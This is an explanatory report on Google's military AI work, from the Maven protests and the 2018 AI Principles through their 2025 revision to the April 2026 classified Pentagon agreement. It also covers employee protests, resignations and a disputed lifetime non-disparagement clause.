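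The larger replacement was Palantir. Competing with several other companies, it spent six months building a trial version of a single screen for the military's video, maps and detections. This became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in one day. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

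By April 2026 every American combatant command was using the system, and Manson told Hendrix that it was supporting the war against Iran. By then Central Command had announced that it had hit more than 12,000 targets, a thousand of them in the first 24 hours. It acknowledged using AI tools but did not name Maven. Manson identified Maven from separate reporting, and she cautioned that the pace of the strikes was not necessarily due to AI.

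The academics who wrote to Google in 2018 were partly right about human review. A commander still makes the final decision to strike. But when Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in the decision process where a person had been involved, and software was taking over three of them. One officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

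## Google's AI Principles, from 2018 to the 2026 Pentagon agreement

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, six days after Diane Greene told her staff that Maven would have no successor. The principles were the company's answer to the second demand in the employees' letter, for a written policy against building warfare technology. In its post *AI at Google* (2018), Google described them as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions.

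Most of the post sets out seven general objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. The passage that mattered to the Maven protesters was a list of four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy":

1. Technology likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
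2. Weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".
3. Technology that gathers or uses information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Technology with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google added that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It said it would look for more such work. The employees had asked for a promise never to build "warfare technology", but Google made a narrower promise about weapons. Fortune's report that day was titled *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

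### Would the Principles have barred Maven?

Maven's software was not a weapon, so the second clause could cover it only as an "other" technology. Its principal purpose would then have to be to cause or directly facilitate injury. Google could point to the Pentagon's founding memo, in which the team's assigned task was to automate video analysis, and to the fact that most drone flights involve no strike. The word "implementation" is less helpful to Google, because it seems to cover how customers use a technology as well as why someone built it.

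Even so, the technology has to facilitate injury "directly". In 2018 an analyst checked each box on the screen and other people decided whether to strike, so at least two human decisions came between Google's software and any death. On an ordinary reading, the clause would have allowed the object detector. Google would have found it harder to defend the clickable targeting dot that Drew Cukor wanted, and harder still to defend the system Palantir later built.

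The surveillance clause prohibits only surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". The clause seems a better fit because the software clearly used information for surveillance, but a critic would still have had to name a norm that the American drone flights broke.

Neither of the other clauses would have been much of an obstacle. The first let Google weigh the benefits and risks itself, and Greene already believed the work was meant to save lives. The fourth concerned a technology's purpose, and few governments would have called fighting ISIS an unlawful purpose, whatever they thought of particular strikes.

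Maven could therefore have passed all four tests. Google's reviewers seem to have read them similarly in 2019, when they let another company run some of the Maven work on Google's ordinary cloud service. In the post, Google had said it would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or "developing custom solutions". That distinction counted against Google's own work on Maven, which was partly custom-built, and in favour of renting servers to another company.

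### Nolan's critique of the wording

Nolan thought the ban on weapons did not cover most of what Google wanted to sell. She told the Internet Health Report that the weapon is only "the tip of the spear". Behind each use of a weapon is "a whole lot of surveillance and analysis", she said, "and that's the part Google's interested in". Google could keep to the ban and still work on every step of the kill chain before the strike.

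Nolan thought the surveillance clause was empty. She said there are no treaties or commonly accepted rules on surveillance, only "a free for all where the powerful do what they want", and that international norms are "whatever the Five Eyes countries want to do". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If American practice sets the norm, the Pentagon can hardly violate it, so the clause could never have stopped Google from selling to the Pentagon.

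Nolan is right about the weapons clause. She overstates a little on surveillance, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. But the covenant does not specify how much filming from the air is arbitrary, and the United States has long maintained that it does not apply outside American territory, where Maven's drones flew. The surveillance clause might have given Google a reason to turn away a government that wanted to track its critics, but it would have been very little use against Maven.

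Google's main reason for the wording was that many technologies have multiple uses. It said it would therefore consider a technology's primary purpose and how closely the technology was related to a harmful use. A ban on anything that helps an army injure people would cover even maps, email and file storage. Google also argued that its military work could keep "service members and civilians safe". It did not explain why it chose international norms as the standard for surveillance, though a company with customers in many countries might prefer them to any one country's law.

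There is also some evidence that the Principles restrained Google. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for the JEDI cloud contract, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit them. It also said it lacked security certifications that parts of the contract required, so it might have lost anyway. Beatrice Nolan, the Fortune reporter, writes that the Maven dispute left Google wary of defence projects in general. According to the New York Times, some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped a military contract in 2018. Their hesitation had more to do with the protest than with the four clauses.

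### Back to the Pentagon, and the 2025 revision

By November 2021 Google wanted Pentagon cloud work again. The Pentagon had awarded the JEDI contract to Microsoft and then scrapped it. It was likely to divide the successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, among several companies. Carpenter (2021) noted in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* that Google's part was still too unclear to tell whether it would break the Principles.

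Michael Brown, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that the 2018 protesters had caught Google's managers "flat-footed" even though the company's veterans and their families outnumbered the protesters. Carpenter's figures roughly support his claim about the numbers. The 4,000 signatories made up about 4 percent of the workforce, and veterans or serving members about 5 percent, but the figures do not show which side the veterans were on. The Alphabet Workers Union, which then had 800 members, promised to fight the new contract and "win again". However, in December 2022 Google received a share of the $9 billion contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

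On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google replaced it with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7 and others had since published shared frameworks for its use. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI and wanted democracies to lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

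Manyika and Hassabis did not mention weapons or surveillance. Their argument about competition explains why Google wanted more national security work, but the company could have done much of that work and still refused to build weapons. The point about general-purpose technology is a better reason for a revision. The old weapons clause depended on knowing a technology's principal purpose, which is hard to identify when thousands of customers build on one model.

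The new version of Google's principles dropped the 2018 rule against weapons, which had applied regardless of the benefits. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Google promised to continue weighing benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law and human rights. Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", because this weighing had always been the fundamental part.

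Google still turned down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had advanced. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg News referred to an internal ethics review.

### The April 2026 agreement

By then the Pentagon was a large user of Gemini, Google's main AI model. It had launched GenAI.mil, a platform based on Gemini, in December 2025. In March 2026 Google began to supply the Pentagon's three million staff with agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as summarising meeting notes. The agents ran on unclassified networks, but Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that classified and top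 secret systems would follow.

On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google described it as an amendment to its existing contract that included API access, which lets the customer's software send requests to the model. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) said the deal's main term allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Classified networks carry work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

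In the contract, Google and the Pentagon agree that the AI is not meant for the two uses that worried employees most, mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, and that it "should not be used" for either. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also accepted that it has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal institute LawAI, concluded that Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use.

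OpenAI, by contrast, kept full control over the safety systems in its own Pentagon deal, according to The Decoder. Bullock also thought OpenAI had won a real contractual guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other passages might undermine it.

Making Google's language binding would not have fixed all of these problems. The surveillance language covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not protect the people abroad whom Laura Nolan worried about in 2018. Even within the United States, agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it. Maven as it stood in 2018 would have satisfied the weapons language because a person reviewed what the software found.

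The 2018 Principles might not have stopped the agreement either, since Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure people, but they would have required Google to evaluate the likely uses. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who campaigned against the deal, objected that Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of uses it never hears about. In their letter, the employees argued that Google could neither see nor limit what the military did with its AI on air-gapped systems, like those it had wanted Nolan's team to build, and that the only safe course was to refuse.

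Google publicly defended the agreement, saying in a statement that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technology, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

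Google could also point out that its competitors OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. A federal judge called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but Anthropic was still fighting it in court in May. Google therefore had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing, but this does not explain why it seems to have accepted weaker terms than OpenAI, which also dealt with the Pentagon.

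### Why the employees had less leverage

AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents had signed the 2026 letter. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatories, according to one anonymous DeepMind researcher. Far more people, at least 4,000, had signed the Maven letter, although Google had grown a great deal since then.

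Laura Nolan gave Fortune several explanations that month. She said that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that companies wanted to move money into AI that they thought might even replace engineers. She also said that staff had never been particularly well organised, because employers had usually treated them well and they saw little need for it. She believed that Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication. It had closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network, where the 2018 campaign had begun.

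The events of 2026 fit her account of the closed channels. The DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues did not know about the letter. Turner could still post in a DeepMind discussion channel, where one of his messages drew more than 125 heart reactions, but he understood that Google frowned on organising there. He noted who had reacted and approached them privately. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that employees learned of the signing from news stories shared in group chats, after senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in.

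Better organisation might not have been enough, however. In 2018 Google had little to lose by giving up Maven, and the Pentagon had not yet blacklisted an American AI company for refusing its terms. Nine engineers could also delay Maven's move to Google's cloud by refusing to build one feature. The Pentagon now buys a version of Gemini, the model Google develops for everyone, so an engineer who improves Gemini has no separate military task to refuse.

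Some employees have tried to fix the weakness that Nolan described. DeepMind staff began a union drive with the Communication Workers Union, partly to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 98 percent backed it in a vote of the union's members at DeepMind, but that figure does not measure support among colleagues who had not joined.

### Turner, Liguori and Nolan

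Turner and Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, both left over military work, but they had less inside knowledge than Nolan. A colleague had told Nolan about Maven months before most of Google knew. Turner followed the Pentagon talks mainly through the press. Liguori's objections began with Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract, which she knew nothing about when she joined in 2023.

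Turner made the most elaborate attempt to change the outcome. He thought Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit but might listen to a few people it could not replace, above all Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. By his account, he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean and then persuaded him to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. He also wrote 25 pages of proposed contract rules, which would have required human control over each use of force and barred the AI from profiling people not already under investigation. Under the proposal, a review body of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts. Hassabis referred the proposal to policy staff, but Google signed before they had evaluated it, and Turner then resigned.

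Dean may have slowed the deal slightly. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures on the brief added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about the company. But the contract contains no binding limit of the kind he wanted. He left Google in August, far too late to affect the signing, and Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind the same month (Fortune, 2026).

Liguori tried to persuade her colleagues. She wrote to her team about Nimbus, but a senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a meeting. She told Breese that when she posted news articles about it, the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide". She signed the April letter, and the day after the Pentagon deal became public she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. In her farewell letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon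 Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would "definitely be a net evil". Her objection was much broader than Nolan's, which was to particular military and surveillance uses.

None of the three stopped a contract by resigning. Google had decided to let Maven lapse by the time Nolan left, and it had signed the 2026 agreement by the time Turner and Liguori resigned. Nolan, though, belonged to a campaign that had won its main demand.

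### The lifetime ban on criticism

Nolan had left partly to speak more freely. Speaking out was riskier for Liguori because her contract contained a non-disparagement clause that forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The clause itself became disputed after two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over military work and British colleagues checked their own contracts. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about it, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting. One said that even if Google could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

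British law overrides contract terms that stop workers from making legally protected disclosures, such as reports of a crime. But it may not protect an engineer who objects to a lawful weapons contract only on moral grounds.

In early November Google partly gave way. New employees will no longer face restrictions after they leave, but existing contracts remain unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Breese reports that an executive also told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. Current employees therefore depend on the executive's assurance for protection. Breese credits Liguori, who had spoken publicly despite the clause, with helping to force the change.
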